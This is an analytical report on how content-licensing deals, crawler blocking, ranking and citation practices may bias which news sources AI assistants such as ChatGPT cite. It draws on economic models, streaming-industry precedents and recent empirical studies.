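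If a seller earns more per customer by raising its price, consumers get a worse deal, and the intermediary's bias always harms them. De Cornière and Taylor call this "conflict". A free website funded by advertising may instead earn more by investing in better content, because advertisers pay more to appear next to it. In this case, which they call "congruence", consumers can end up better off than without bias, even though the intermediary sends some of them to the wrong site.

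News is a case of congruence only if a publisher earns more when the assistant uses it more. Otherwise the *Ledger* has no reason to invest, even though it can spread the cost of an investigation over all its readers. Under a flat fee, additional citations bring it nothing unless users click through. Developers also don't own their partners, so a developer that has paid a flat fee has no share in the partner's profits and lacks the motive that drives the bias in this model.

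An intermediary can have a commercial motive for bias without any contract or ownership. In *Integration and search engine bias* (2014), de Cornière and Taylor found that a search engine that competes with publishers for advertisers is biased against those that display many ads. OpenAI now sells ads too. If it had a similar motive, it might disfavour some publishers whether or not they are partners.

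### Steering towards cheaper content

The model closest to a per-use fee is about streaming. *Streaming platform and strategic recommendation bias* (Bourreau and Gaudin, 2022) describes a service that charges subscribers a flat monthly price and pays royalties to two content providers according to how much of each catalogue people consume. Subscribers pay the same whatever they play, so only the service, which controls the recommendations, has a reason to favour the catalogue with lower royalties.

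In the 2018 working paper, each subscriber has an ideal mix of the two catalogues. If the recommended mix differs from her ideal by a share d, she loses t × d², where t measures how much subscribers mind the difference. When one catalogue costs Δ more than the other, the most profitable policy is to increase every subscriber's share of the cheaper one by Δ/(Δ + 2t), up to a maximum of 100%.

For example, suppose each subscriber values a month of her ideal mix at $10 and t is 4. A month of only catalogue A costs the service $3 in royalties, and a month of only B costs $5, so Δ is 2 and A's share rises by 2/10, or 20 percentage points. A subscriber who would like half of each gets 70% A. The service saves 40 cents in royalties on her and lowers its price by 16 cents to keep her. If subscribers mind the change more, so that t is 9, the increase falls to 10 points.

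Subscribers who can search for themselves also limit the bias. If a subscriber values the effort of finding her own music at 4 cents, and t is again 4, she will ignore the recommendations once they are more than 10 points from her ideal mix.

Providers that know the service will steer users away from the more expensive catalogue have a reason to undercut each other. In the example, both end up charging $4 instead of the $10 they would charge if the service never steered. Because their royalties are then equal, the service recommends each user's ideal mix. A platform's ability to steer can therefore reduce what suppliers earn even when its recommendations show no bias. Similarly, an AI developer's control over citations could have affected its content deals even if a study found no partner preference in its assistant's answers.

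Bourreau and Gaudin also consider a service that owns one of the catalogues and so pays nothing per play for it. With the same $10 and t of 4, the independent provider charges $8 and the service shifts subscribers 50 points towards its own content. A flat-fee licence resembles ownership in that each additional use is free once the developer has signed.

The model assumes a monopoly whose subscribers know both their own tastes and how the service recommends. Steering is riskier for ChatGPT than in the model because it has competitors, but safer because its users don't know which pages it passed over. A streaming service needs a licence for nearly everything it plays, whereas an assistant can often use an unlicensed web page for free. A partner that charges per use is therefore usually the more expensive option, so the model implies a bias against that partner.

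Recent models of AI licensing mostly deal with other questions. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) examines whether sharing AI revenue with creators keeps them on a marketplace that sells both human and AI-generated work. Chan (2026), in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, shows that an AI platform that gives too little weight to future content will send publishers too few visitors. Costly reporting can then become unsustainable even if every answer is accurate and users are fully rational. Users could lose good sources this way even without steering.

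*Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* points out that any number of crawlers can read a page without displacing one another, so unlike search advertising, crawling has no scarce slots to auction. But an AI assistant's answer has room for only a few citations, so those places are scarce and a developer could trade them.

### An illustrative rule for choosing between two pages

The main ideas in these models fit into one inequality. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and there is no evidence that any developer uses such a formula. Suppose an assistant can base its answer either on a partner's page or on the best unlicensed page it has found. The developer does better with the partner's page if

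m(vP − vU) + b + r − p > 0

vP and vU are the values of the partner's page and the unlicensed page to the user, in points on some scale of quality. m is what one point of quality earns the developer. b stands for side benefits of using the partner's page, such as goodwill when the contract comes up for renewal. r is the legal cost that the developer avoids by leaving the unlicensed page alone, and p is the per-use fee. Using the partner's page is worth m × vP + b − p, and using the other page is worth m × vU − r. The inequality compares the two.

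Suppose m is 0.5 cents per point, and b and r add up to 0.2 cents. Under a flat fee, p is zero, so the partner's page can be up to 0.4 points worse and still be chosen, since 0.5 × 0.4 is 0.2. If the developer instead pays 0.5 cents per use, using the partner's page costs it a net 0.3 cents, so the page must be more than 0.6 points better to be chosen.

Suppose the county's notice about the Eastmoor bridge scores 8.0 and the *Ledger*'s story scores 7.7. Under a flat fee, the developer does better by using the *Ledger*, and the resident gets a slightly worse answer because of the deal, which is harmful skew. Now suppose the *Ledger*'s story scores 8.5 and the county's notice still scores 8.0. Under a per-use fee, the developer does better by using the notice. The deal has made the partner's article less likely to appear, which is the opposite of partner preference, but the resident again gets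 a worse answer.

The form of payment can therefore reverse the bias, while the total amount is a poor predictor of its direction. A flat fee of $250 million gives a p of zero, whereas a per-use contract worth a few thousand dollars gives a positive p.

Under a flat fee, the developer's preference depends entirely on b and r, and nobody has published an estimate of either. If both are zero, the developer has no reason to prefer a flat-fee partner to an unlicensed page, because using either source costs nothing extra.

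r may well be close to zero. Lawsuits over training concern copying that has already taken place, and citing a partner once more does nothing to reduce that liability. r is positive only if using the unlicensed page in an answer could itself lead to a claim, for instance because the answer repeats much of the article.

b is easier to believe in. A developer that also sells software to a publisher has two reasons to keep it happy. ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) warns that early access and other preferential terms can give some AI companies an advantage over rivals, and a developer could lose such terms if a neglected partner declined to renew. Managers may also simply want to see some use of content that has cost them millions. That is poor economic reasoning, since the money is gone either way, but it is common enough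 in companies.

The case for steering is stronger when both pages belong to partners. If the developer pays one partner a flat fee and the other 0.5 cents per use, then, all else equal, it does better using the flat-fee partner's page unless the other page is more than one point better. This is another form of Bourreau and Gaudin's result, and it doesn't depend on guesses about goodwill or lawsuits.

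### Competition and what users notice

Competition and users' ability to judge answers both have their effect by changing m. Suppose an answer gets one point worse. If one user in 100 notices, one in 20 of those leaves for good, and each departure costs the developer $10 in future profit, then m is 0.01 × 0.05 × $10, or half a cent. If a good rival is easy to switch to and one in five of those who notice leaves, m rises to 2 cents. If the departure rate stays at one in 20 but only half as many users notice, m falls to 0.25 cents.

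| m, in cents per point | Flat fee: partner's page can be worse by up to | Fee of 0.5 cents per use: partner's page must be better by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.5 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 2 | 0.1 points | 0.15 points |

A high m reduces the bias in both directions. If m is zero, quality does not matter to the developer, so it would always choose the flat-fee partner and never the one with the per-use fee.

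Competition may raise m less than expected. In an article on search engines, Burguet, Caminal and Ellman (2017) note that small switching costs, habit and delays in detecting worse results weaken competitive pressure. They quote a 1998 paper by Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, who called search engine bias "particularly insidious" because even experts find search engines hard to evaluate. Habit and switching costs may be greater with assistants, since someone who has let ChatGPT save facts about her for a year would have to start again with another assistant.

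m probably also varies by subject. A programmer soon finds out that a piece of code doesn't work, and may cancel her subscription. The Eastmoor resident may never connect her wasted drive to the bridge with the source that ChatGPT chose, and even if she did, she would be unlikely to give up an assistant that she mostly uses for other things. News, where many of the deals are, may be one of the areas in which developers lose least by steering.

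### Guarantees, caps and other terms

Traffic guarantees add another term to the rule. Suppose a contract promises the *Ledger* a certain number of visits each quarter, and the developer owes 12 cents for every visit short of that number. If one citation in 20 leads to a visit, each citation saves the developer an average of 0.6 cents while the developer is on course to miss the target. With m at 0.5 cents again, a flat-fee partner's page can be 1.6 points worse and still be cited, compared with 0.4 points without the guarantee. Under the per-use fee of 0.5 cents, the partner's page can be 0.6 points worse, whereas without the guarantee it had to be 0.6 points better.

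Guaranteeing a partner a number of visits can turn a developer's reason to avoid that partner into a reason to favour it. The effect disappears once the developer has delivered the promised visits, or if it is certain to deliver them anyway. Researchers who suspected a guarantee could look for a rise in citations of the partner late in an accounting period. OpenAI has announced no such guarantee.

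Caps and minimum payments weaken the reason to avoid a per-use partner. If a contract charges per use up to a maximum of $50 million a year, and the developer expects to pay that maximum anyway, each additional use is effectively free, even early in the year. Likewise, if the developer must pay at least $10 million and expects to use less content than that would buy, additional use costs it nothing extra. Volume discounts, which ProMarket mentions as a possible feature of licensing deals, also lower the price of additional use.

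The definition of a "use" matters too. If the fee applies only to citations, the developer can save money by letting the assistant rely on the *Ledger*'s article without citing it. The user would then get the article's information without being able to check where it came from.

### What streaming services have done

The clearest example of steering by cost is the online radio company Pandora. In 2014 Merlin, a coalition of independent record labels, agreed to accept lower royalties from Pandora in exchange for more plays. In a US case about royalty rates, quoted by Bourreau and Gaudin, Pandora said that its effective rate fell as it steered towards Merlin's recordings. It also said that it could steer towards or away from particular record companies, and that it had "precisely that ability".

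In making this argument, Pandora had a reason to state its power strongly, because a service that can easily play less of a label's music has a good case for paying that label less. But it also had evidence from "steering experiments", described in testimony by Stephen McBride, in which Pandora changed how often it played recordings according to who owned them. Total listening hours hardly changed, and in most cases the difference was not statistically significant.

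The rule's m seems to have been very low for changes of the size Pandora tried. But listening hours are a rough measure of satisfaction, since people can enjoy the music somewhat less and still leave the radio on.

Spotify offers a similar exchange through Discovery Mode. In *Dance to My Tune! Discovery Mode and Built-in Recommendation Bias*, Gambato and Sandrini (2025) describe content providers accepting lower royalties in return for a bias in what users hear. In their model, users respond by adjusting what they listen to, which limits what Spotify can gain.

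The evidence about Netflix is weaker. Bourreau and Gaudin cite reports that it recommended its own series *House of Cards* to most subscribers whatever they had watched, and a 2013 New York Times article that suggested its algorithms might favour such productions. Netflix might have recommended the series widely because it was popular. There is better evidence from when Netflix posted DVDs to customers. When the film that best suited a customer was out of stock, the system recommended another. This saved Netflix money on new discs but spared customers a wait, so it is not a clear case of steering against users' interests.

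When a customer qualified for two Amazon marketing emails, one about books and one about video games, a spokesperson said the company would send the one with "higher average revenue-per-mail-sent". As with Pandora's choice, which depended on royalties, the company's finances helped decide what people saw. *Streaming Platforms*, a summary from the German economic research institute ZEW, makes the broader claim that streaming services gain by promoting content with low licence fees. The claim rests on a theoretical study, although the summary's headline reads like an observation about actual services.

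These examples make it plausible that a per-use fee could influence what an assistant cites, but they are weaker evidence of how large the effect would be. Steering would be easier for an AI developer than for Pandora, because users often can't tell whether an answer is wrong, while listeners can tell at once whether they like a song. But a developer that steered users to a wrong date or a false medical claim could damage its reputation far more than a radio service would by playing too much independent music.

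The Merlin agreement and Discovery Mode also show that suppliers can accept a lower rate from a platform in return for prominence. A publisher could offer an AI developer the same exchange. If the *Ledger* cut its fee from 0.5 cents to 0.1 cents per use, its page would no longer have to be 0.6 points better than the alternative to be chosen, and could even be 0.2 points worse. Such an exchange is conceivable, since OpenAI's Preferred Publisher Program offered both money and "priority placement", according to a leaked deck. But there is no public evidence that any publisher took less money in return for better placement.

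## How licences and blocking decide what an assistant can read

An assistant can favour partners even if its ranking system treats every page alike. If partners supply their articles while other publishers block the assistant, partners face fewer competitors for a place in the answer.

Suppose the *National Ledger* and the *Eastmoor Courier* both block an assistant's crawlers, so the assistant answers questions about the town from the county's website and a forum. The *Ledger* then signs a content deal and lifts its block. The ranking system doesn't change, but the *Ledger* goes from no citations to 40 in every 100 answers. All 40 are partner preference, because the assistant couldn't have read the paper without the deal. If the *Ledger* had never blocked the crawlers, it might have had those 40 citations before it signed, in which case the deal would have changed nothing. The size of the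 preference therefore depends on whether the *Ledger* would have blocked the crawlers without a deal. Researchers can find some evidence of this in a public file called robots.txt.

### How publishers keep crawlers out

Robots.txt is a plain text file on a website that lists which pages each crawler may visit. Martijn Koster devised the system in 1994, and Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, later set it out as a formal internet standard. The publisher names a crawler and then allows or disallows parts of the site. With the following file, the *Courier* would keep its articles out of OpenAI's training data but stay in ChatGPT's search results:

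```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

This is only a request. The standard describes the rules as "not a form of access authorization" and advises publishers who need real protection to use something like a password.

GPTBot collects pages that OpenAI may use for training, while OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT search. Only a block on OAI-SearchBot keeps a site out of search answers, and even then ChatGPT may show a navigational link to it. Figures on how many publishers block GPTBot therefore overstate how many are missing from ChatGPT's answers.

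OpenAI has a third program, ChatGPT-User, which may visit a page when a user asks a question. OpenAI's documentation used to say that robots.txt applied to all three, but the company removed that wording for ChatGPT-User in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. It now says the rules "may not apply" because a user initiated the visit. Perplexity's equivalent "generally ignores robots.txt rules", according to company documentation quoted in *Perplexity-User* by Can AI See It.

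Google's Google-Extended setting covers both the training of Gemini models and the use of a site's content in the Gemini app's answers, so a publisher can't refuse one and allow the other. The setting doesn't remove a site from the AI answers in Google Search, as PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* explains. Google began testing a separate control for those answers in June 2026, with Britain's competition regulator involved. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google promises that opting out will not affect a site's ranking in ordinary search results.

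Paywalls are a stronger barrier, because a crawler without a subscription gets only what the site shows to everyone. But AI bots can still get around them. *Great Disappearance Acts* cites a 2025 account by Henk van Ess of bots that reconstruct paywalled articles from live searches of social media and other sources. A lawsuit gives the developer a reason to avoid the publisher's pages but doesn't block access to them.

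### Which publishers block, and which make an exception for OpenAI

Reliable news outlets block AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) checked the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets and found that 34.2% blocked GPTBot. The rate was 55.4% among outlets that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check scores highly for factual reporting and 3.7% among those it scores low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found a similar contrast. It checked the files of 13 popular misinformation sites by hand, and nine did not fully block any AI crawler.

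Some newspapers that block other AI companies allow OpenAI access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti name The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, The Washington Post and Le Monde, and they attribute the exceptions to licensing agreements. All six belong to publishers that have deals with OpenAI. This is good evidence that deals change what ChatGPT can read, because a newspaper that blocks other AI companies would probably have blocked OpenAI too if OpenAI weren't paying.

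Such restrictions may cover a large amount of information. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, removed questions whose source websites restrict AI use, which reduced the set from 2,664 questions to 1,855, a loss of 30.4%. Many of those questions are obscure, and their answers may appear on few websites. But some of the restrictions probably apply only to training, so an assistant could still have found some of the answers by searching.

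### What happened to traffic when publishers blocked Perplexity

*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026), the most detailed study of blocking and AI traffic, followed 8,082 news and media domains from January 2022 to December 2025. It combined Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings with archived robots.txt files and the analytics company SEMrush's estimates of how many visitors each site received from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, Claude, Grok and ordinary search. It counted a site as blocking an assistant only if the site shut out a crawler used for search or for answering users, and ignored blocks on crawlers used solely for training.

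By that measure, 3,224 domains had blocked at least one assistant at some point. By December 2025, 2,613 had blocked ChatGPT and 2,331 had blocked Perplexity, while 484 had blocked Claude and 271 had blocked Grok. Gemini had the highest count, 2,871, but this falls to 412 when blocks on Google-Extended are left out. Some of the publishers that blocked Google-Extended may have wanted only to keep their work out of training.

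The publishers that block assistants are mostly reliable newspapers, and few are very small. Outlets with high factual ratings make up 54.5% of the sample but 85 to 97% of the blockers, depending on the assistant. Newspapers make up about a quarter of the sample but 47 to 96% of the blockers. The smallest fifth of sites make up at most 8% of the blockers.

Zhou and colleagues studied how blocking Perplexity, the assistant for which they had the longest record, affected the traffic it sent to publishers. They compared traffic to the 2,309 domains that blocked it with traffic to the 5,427 that never did, before and after each block. The two groups had followed similar trends before the blocks. They estimated that a block reduced a publisher's visitors from Perplexity by 46 to 48%.

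Some visits may have continued because Perplexity's user-triggered program can still fetch pages that its main crawler is barred from. If a publisher lifts its block as part of a deal, and the effect is fully reversible, its traffic from the assistant would rise by about 89%, enough to undo the estimated 47% fall.

To see where the displaced traffic went, the researchers looked at what happened to a publisher when similar publishers blocked Perplexity. When the traffic-weighted share of blockers among publishers of the same size rose by 10 percentage points, a publisher's own visits from Perplexity rose by about 52%. The increase was 17% when the comparison was with publishers with similar factual ratings, and only 4% with those with similar politics. Most of the gains went to the largest publishers, and small ones gained almost nothing. When outlets with low factual ratings blocked Perplexity,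 other low-rated outlets lost visits, which suggests that the traffic moved to higher-rated sources.

This second result is less secure than the first. In any month, publishers of the same size face nearly the same amount of blocking by their peers, so the method largely compares how fast traffic grew for large and small publishers. Large publishers blocked more over the years, and they may also have gained Perplexity visitors faster for other reasons as the service grew. The researchers' placebo test, which shuffled publishers' sizes and ratings at random, can't rule this out because random groups wouldn't differ in growth the way large and small publishers do.

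### How assistants' sources compare with those of ordinary search

Zhou and colleagues also compared the sites that assistants sent people to in 2025 with those people reached through ordinary search. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the sites' traffic shares and multiplies the total by 10,000. Ordinary search scored 57, equivalent to about 175 sites with equal shares. Grok scored 166, equivalent to 60 equal sites, and Perplexity scored 475, equivalent to 21. The other three assistants scored between these two.

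Their factual index averages the sites' factual ratings, weighted by traffic, on a scale from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). Ordinary search scored 2.50 and the assistants scored between 1.68 (Perplexity) and 2.18 (Grok), so the assistants sent people to more reliable sources on average. Part of the reason is that academic journals received 10 to 16% of the assistants' traffic, compared with 1.7% of traffic from search. Newspapers received 6 to 13% of the assistants' traffic, compared with 23.6% from search.

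Blocking should make these scores worse, because reliable publishers block assistants the most. The researchers tested this by recalculating the scores each month for the sites that had not blocked a given assistant, weighting each site by its search traffic in 2022. For ChatGPT and Perplexity, the remaining sites became less reliable on average. Among the sites still open to Perplexity, traffic also became slightly more concentrated. But the concentration of Perplexity's actual traffic more than doubled, from about 260 in late 2022 to about 590 at the end of 2025. Blocking therefore explains only a small part of that rise, and the rest must come from how Perplexity selects sources or from what its users ask and click.

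The study can't show how much content deals contribute, because it has no variable for them. A partner that reopened its site to ChatGPT looks the same in the data as a publisher that never blocked it. The traffic figures are also estimates, the causal results apply only to Perplexity, and visits are not the same as citations.

### Why Grok cites the BBC and GPT-5 hardly does

AI assistants vary widely in how often they cite the BBC. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. The questions came from BBC stories published the same day, and the researchers told the models to cite their sources. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and GPT-5 in 0.2%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini never cited it.

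Suzgun and colleagues think the gap probably has as much to do with law and crawling policy as with search quality. The BBC enforces its robots.txt restrictions and has threatened legal action against AI companies, including Perplexity, for using its content without permission. A developer that complies will cite the BBC less. Grok's higher rate may therefore reflect more permissive crawling. The researchers cite a report by the security company DataDome that one request for Grok to fetch a page led to 16 visits from 12 internet addresses, none of them identified as belonging to Grok or its developer, xAI.

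This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The models use different search systems, so GPT-5 might have cited the BBC less than Grok even if the BBC had allowed every crawler.

Models could answer most of the questions without the BBC. Claude got 90.4% right without ever citing it, and GPT-5 got 85.0%, compared with 95.0% for Grok. Other outlets had evidently reported most of the same facts. The multiple-choice format inflates all these systems' scores, though. In a one-day check without answer options, average accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points.

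The BBC's case suggests that blocking can produce a huge difference in citations with no deal involved. This complicates comparisons between partners and other publishers. If ChatGPT cites the Guardian, an OpenAI partner, far more often than the BBC, the BBC's block could account for much of the gap. The block could also help explain why an audit by Britain's Institute for Public Policy Research found the BBC absent from ChatGPT's UK news answers.

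### What blocking costs a publisher

If a publisher loses readers by blocking AI crawlers, it has more reason to accept a deal. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, December 2025) reported that large publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost 23% of their total traffic and 14% of their human visitors, compared with those that didn't block. The trade press repeated these numbers, including PPC Land in *Blocking AI crawlers doesn't stop citations*.

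Zhao and Berman have since revised the estimate to about 7%. The revised paper, *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, covers blocks before May 2024 and measures traffic over the first six weeks. Three data sources give similar results, but the one that tracks real households is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The fall in traffic is clearest for the 50 largest publishers, and the researchers found no fall for those ranked 101 to 500. In a longer follow-up, the effect loses statistical significance after about 20 weeks.

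Even a 7% loss is surprising, because AI assistants sent publishers very few visitors at the time and blocking a training crawler affects only models trained later. Zhao and Berman suggest that assistants mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them directly. That may have happened, but 7% is a lot for such an indirect effect to cause within six weeks. The true loss in 2023 was probably smaller. It could be larger now that far more people use assistants, and Zhou and colleagues' estimate for Perplexity is more relevant to the current loss.

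Whatever its exact size, the loss seems to fall mainly on large publishers, which are also the ones that developers approach with offers. Signing a deal ends the loss and brings in money. Zhao and Berman note that some publishers may accept the loss for a while to strengthen their position in later licensing talks. And if displaced traffic does go to the big publishers that remain open, a deal is worth more to a publisher that signs while its rivals hold out.

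A small publisher like the *Courier* probably loses little by blocking crawlers, but if no developer offers it a deal, it can only let them in for free or stay out of assistants' answers.

### Whether it is bias to leave out publishers that refuse

A developer could argue that none of this is bias. If the *Courier* blocks the crawler and the assistant cites the *Ledger* instead, the assistant has only done what the *Courier* asked. The *Courier* can lift the block at any time and appear in search results without a contract. Demanding that blocked publishers appear as often as partners would penalise developers for complying with robots.txt, and Grok's high rate of BBC citations may be a result of non-compliance. The deal has also given users an article they could not otherwise have had.

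Much of this is right. An assistant that cites the *Ledger* because it can't read the *Courier* does not show harmful skew, even if the *Courier* has the better story, because harmful skew depends on which sources the assistant could reach. Users are better off than they would be if the assistant could read neither newspaper.

But the developer partly decides which sources its assistant can read, because it chooses which publishers to pay. Many publishers that block AI companies would give them access at the right price. The newspapers that admit OpenAI and block other AI companies are one example. The New York Times is suing OpenAI, yet it licensed its content to Amazon in 2025, according to Jia and colleagues' list of deals. If OpenAI offered money to the *Ledger* and never contacted the *Courier*, it is misleading to say that the *Courier* chose to be absent.

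Choosing whom to pay isn't necessarily biased either. A library can't subscribe to every journal, and few people would call its collection biased if the librarian buys what readers need. But OpenAI's choices have also served other purposes, such as spreading its own technology and, with Folha, ending a lawsuit. If the *Ledger* got its contract because it had good lawyers, users may be missing a better local source for a reason unrelated to their needs. An audit of the ranking system would find nothing wrong, and users can't tell which publishers the assistant couldn't read.

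The developer's argument that publishers are absent by their own choice also depends on how consistently the developer respects their refusals. OpenAI's search answers leave out sites that block OAI-SearchBot, but the company reserves the right to open pages despite robots.txt when a user's question leads to them. The more often it does so, the weaker the argument becomes.

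## How sources are ranked, cited and displayed

An assistant that can read both the *National Ledger* and the *Eastmoor Courier* still has to rank their pages, choose which to cite and decide how prominently to show them. A deal could bias any of these steps. Outsiders have examined each step, mostly for ChatGPT, but few looked for the effect of deals.

### What ChatGPT's index holds for partners and other publishers

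The closest look at ChatGPT's index comes from 1,249 answers that RESONEO, a French consultancy, captured in July 2026 with a browser extension that recorded what OpenAI's servers sent to the browser. Search Engine Journal points out that RESONEO benefits from attention to its findings, because it sells advice on search engine optimisation (SEO), or making websites easier to find, and gives away the extension.

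Until 21 July, each search result carried a label for the system that had supplied it. The label "labrador" meant OpenAI's own index, "bright" and "oxylabs" meant results scraped from Google, and a fourth label, "serp", was rare. On free accounts, OpenAI's index supplied nearly all the results for questions about settled facts, local businesses and products, and about half of those for questions about live events. On paid accounts in "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it answers, about three-quarters of the results came from Google.

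OpenAI therefore has more room to favour partners in free users' answers. Google orders its results without regard to OpenAI's contracts, so OpenAI would have to reorder them afterwards to help a partner. OpenAI controls which pages its own index includes and how they rank.

Suganthan Mohanadasan, an SEO researcher who described the labels in June, at first wrote that labrador "looks like a licensed tier", because the sites it returned included Reuters, the Guardian and The Wall Street Journal. He withdrew the claim in July, after an Italian reader with a free account sent him captures in which the same system returned small Italian sites.

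RESONEO's larger sample supports the correction. An ordinary labrador entry has an extract of about 200 characters from the page, whereas a news entry has a machine-written summary of about 1,100. Hundreds of outlets without a deal got the same format, length and freshness as OpenAI's partners, so an outlet doesn't need a deal to get the long summaries.

### Why the same format doesn't show equal ranking or inclusion

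Two entries can have the same format even if one usually ranks higher on the list. Suppose the *Ledger* and the *Courier* each have a full title and 200 characters of text, but the *Ledger* comes first in 90 of every 100 searches about Eastmoor. RESONEO's comparison would still show OpenAI treating them identically. Search Engine Journal notes that neither RESONEO nor Mohanadasan examined whether a deal gets a page cited more often.

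In RESONEO's own data, ChatGPT cited sites at very different rates once their pages were on the list. Papers from the preprint server arXiv came up more than 2,600 times, and ChatGPT cited them ten times. Most of these entries had no extract, but ChatGPT also cited none of the 117 that had one.

The study doesn't show that the index includes the same share of each publisher's pages either, because it could compare only pages that the index returned. If the index held nine in ten of the *Ledger*'s articles and one in ten of the *Courier*'s, the entries it returned could still look alike. OpenAI says any public website is eligible for ChatGPT search, but eligibility doesn't guarantee that a page will be in the index. RESONEO monitored one domain for 16 days and saw no new pages enter the index, and it doesn't know what would have caused one to be added.

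Partners can also send articles to OpenAI through an API, and ChatGPT can use those articles before any crawler has visited the site, according to Jérôme Salomon of the SEO company Oncrawl, who worked with RESONEO. The results for Reuters are consistent with such a channel. Reuters appeared more often than any other news site in the ChatGPT answers RESONEO captured, yet ten searches for it through OpenAI's programming interface returned nothing.

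If Salomon is right, speed is probably the clearest advantage a deal gives a partner in the index. When the county changes the bridge's reopening date, ChatGPT could have the *Ledger*'s story as soon as the paper sends it, but it wouldn't have the *Courier*'s until a crawler found it.

It is less clear how many articles arrive this way. RESONEO says articles sent by partners carry a "news" tag and crawled articles carry a "search" tag. But it found long news summaries for hundreds of outlets that have no deal. Either the "news" tag covers more than articles sent by partners, or OpenAI gets those outlets' articles from another feed.

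Such questions became harder to answer on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI removed the label that identified each result's supplier. No answer captured from the next day onward contained it. RESONEO now infers the supplier from the format of the entry, since extracts of more than 195 characters almost always came from labrador, but this will stop working if OpenAI changes the format. OpenAI's reason for removing the label is unknown. RESONEO suspects that the company wanted to hide its dependence on Google, and there is no sign that the change had anything to do with publishers.

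The missing label matters because the supplier affects which sources ChatGPT cites. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT citations change when hidden search pipelines switch* reports a test in which Chris Green ran 1,000 prompts up to ten times each. The main supplier changed between runs for 11.6% of the prompts, and when it did, the overlap between the cited addresses fell from 0.273 to 0.149, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. A researcher who saw a partner's citations rise after July could mistake a change of supplier for the effect of a deal.

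### Shorter word limits for some partners

RESONEO found one difference that seems to depend on licensing contracts. Results returned through OpenAI's API carry a word limit, and under ChatGPT's standing instructions, which RESONEO published in March, the model must not paraphrase more than that many words from one source. The default limit is 200 words, but it was 100 for eleven domains, all belonging to known licensees, including Le Monde, The Wall Street Journal, Politico and Bild. RESONEO thinks the lower limit looks like a contract clause.

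If so, these deals reduce how much of a partner's article ChatGPT may use. A publisher could want this, because a shorter paraphrase leaves readers more reason to click. But if the best account of a story is in The Wall Street Journal and a good answer needs 150 words from it, the model has to leave something out or take the rest from another source, and users may get a worse answer.

A third group of sites had a limit of only 25 words. The group includes the Guardian and The Washington Post, which have deals with OpenAI, but also publishers without one, and RESONEO can't explain the grouping. The 25-word limit is hard to reconcile with the "extended summaries" OpenAI announced for the Guardian, unless the consumer version of ChatGPT applies different limits.

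### How much rank affects citation

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, measured how closely ChatGPT's citations follow its own ranking. Every day for 90 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same commercial questions through the companies' APIs. Of these questions, 651 were about home internet service in the United States and 55 about specialised business software. This produced 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations.

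They then sent the home-internet questions to the ChatGPT and Gemini models another 13 times and recorded the searches behind the answers. For ChatGPT, they could see the whole ranked list of pages. On average, ChatGPT retrieved 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked sixth to tenth, and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth.

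Among pages of the same website, how often a page was retrieved and how often it was near the top explained 32% of the variation in citations. The page's own features, such as its headings, length and match with the questions, explained 2.8%. Wording and meaning also explained little of the ranking, which Chen and Koudas attribute to signals they could not observe. A bonus for partners could be one of those signals, but so could factors unrelated to commercial deals, such as a page's popularity.

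A page that ranks first may also be a better page. To separate the effect of position from that of quality, the researchers gave the models eight real sources for each of 100 questions and varied the order. ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers when it was listed first and 43% when it was listed last, a difference of 17.6 percentage points before rounding. Gemini's model cited it in 57 to 59% of answers regardless of position.

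This is the best available estimate of what a ranking bonus could do. If OpenAI moved the *Ledger*'s page from the bottom of a list of eight to the top, with no change to the page itself, ChatGPT would cite it in about 18 more answers in every 100. The move would make no difference on Gemini, although a bonus could still help by getting a page onto the list.

The estimate comes only from tests of small models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and none of the questions were about news. The study also did not include deals as a variable.

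### Models' preferences for particular sources

A source's name can also affect whether a model chooses it. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models from six developers for what they call "latent source preferences". In one experiment, they showed a model two news stories with the same meaning but different outlet names, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the text would choose each outlet about half the time.

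Several models strongly preferred some outlets, and larger models generally had stronger preferences. The preferences varied more for news than for scientific journals or online shops. They also depended on whether the model recognised the source. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when given the service's name, but in only 53% when given its X handle.

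Khan and colleagues then used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. Each model had to choose one of three articles. In some runs the researchers hid the outlets' names, and in others they swapped them. Swapping the names noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Right-leaning articles were chosen more often when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

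Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Chen and Koudas found something similar with products. Even after they told ChatGPT's model that brand names had been assigned at random, it placed the same product description in its top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

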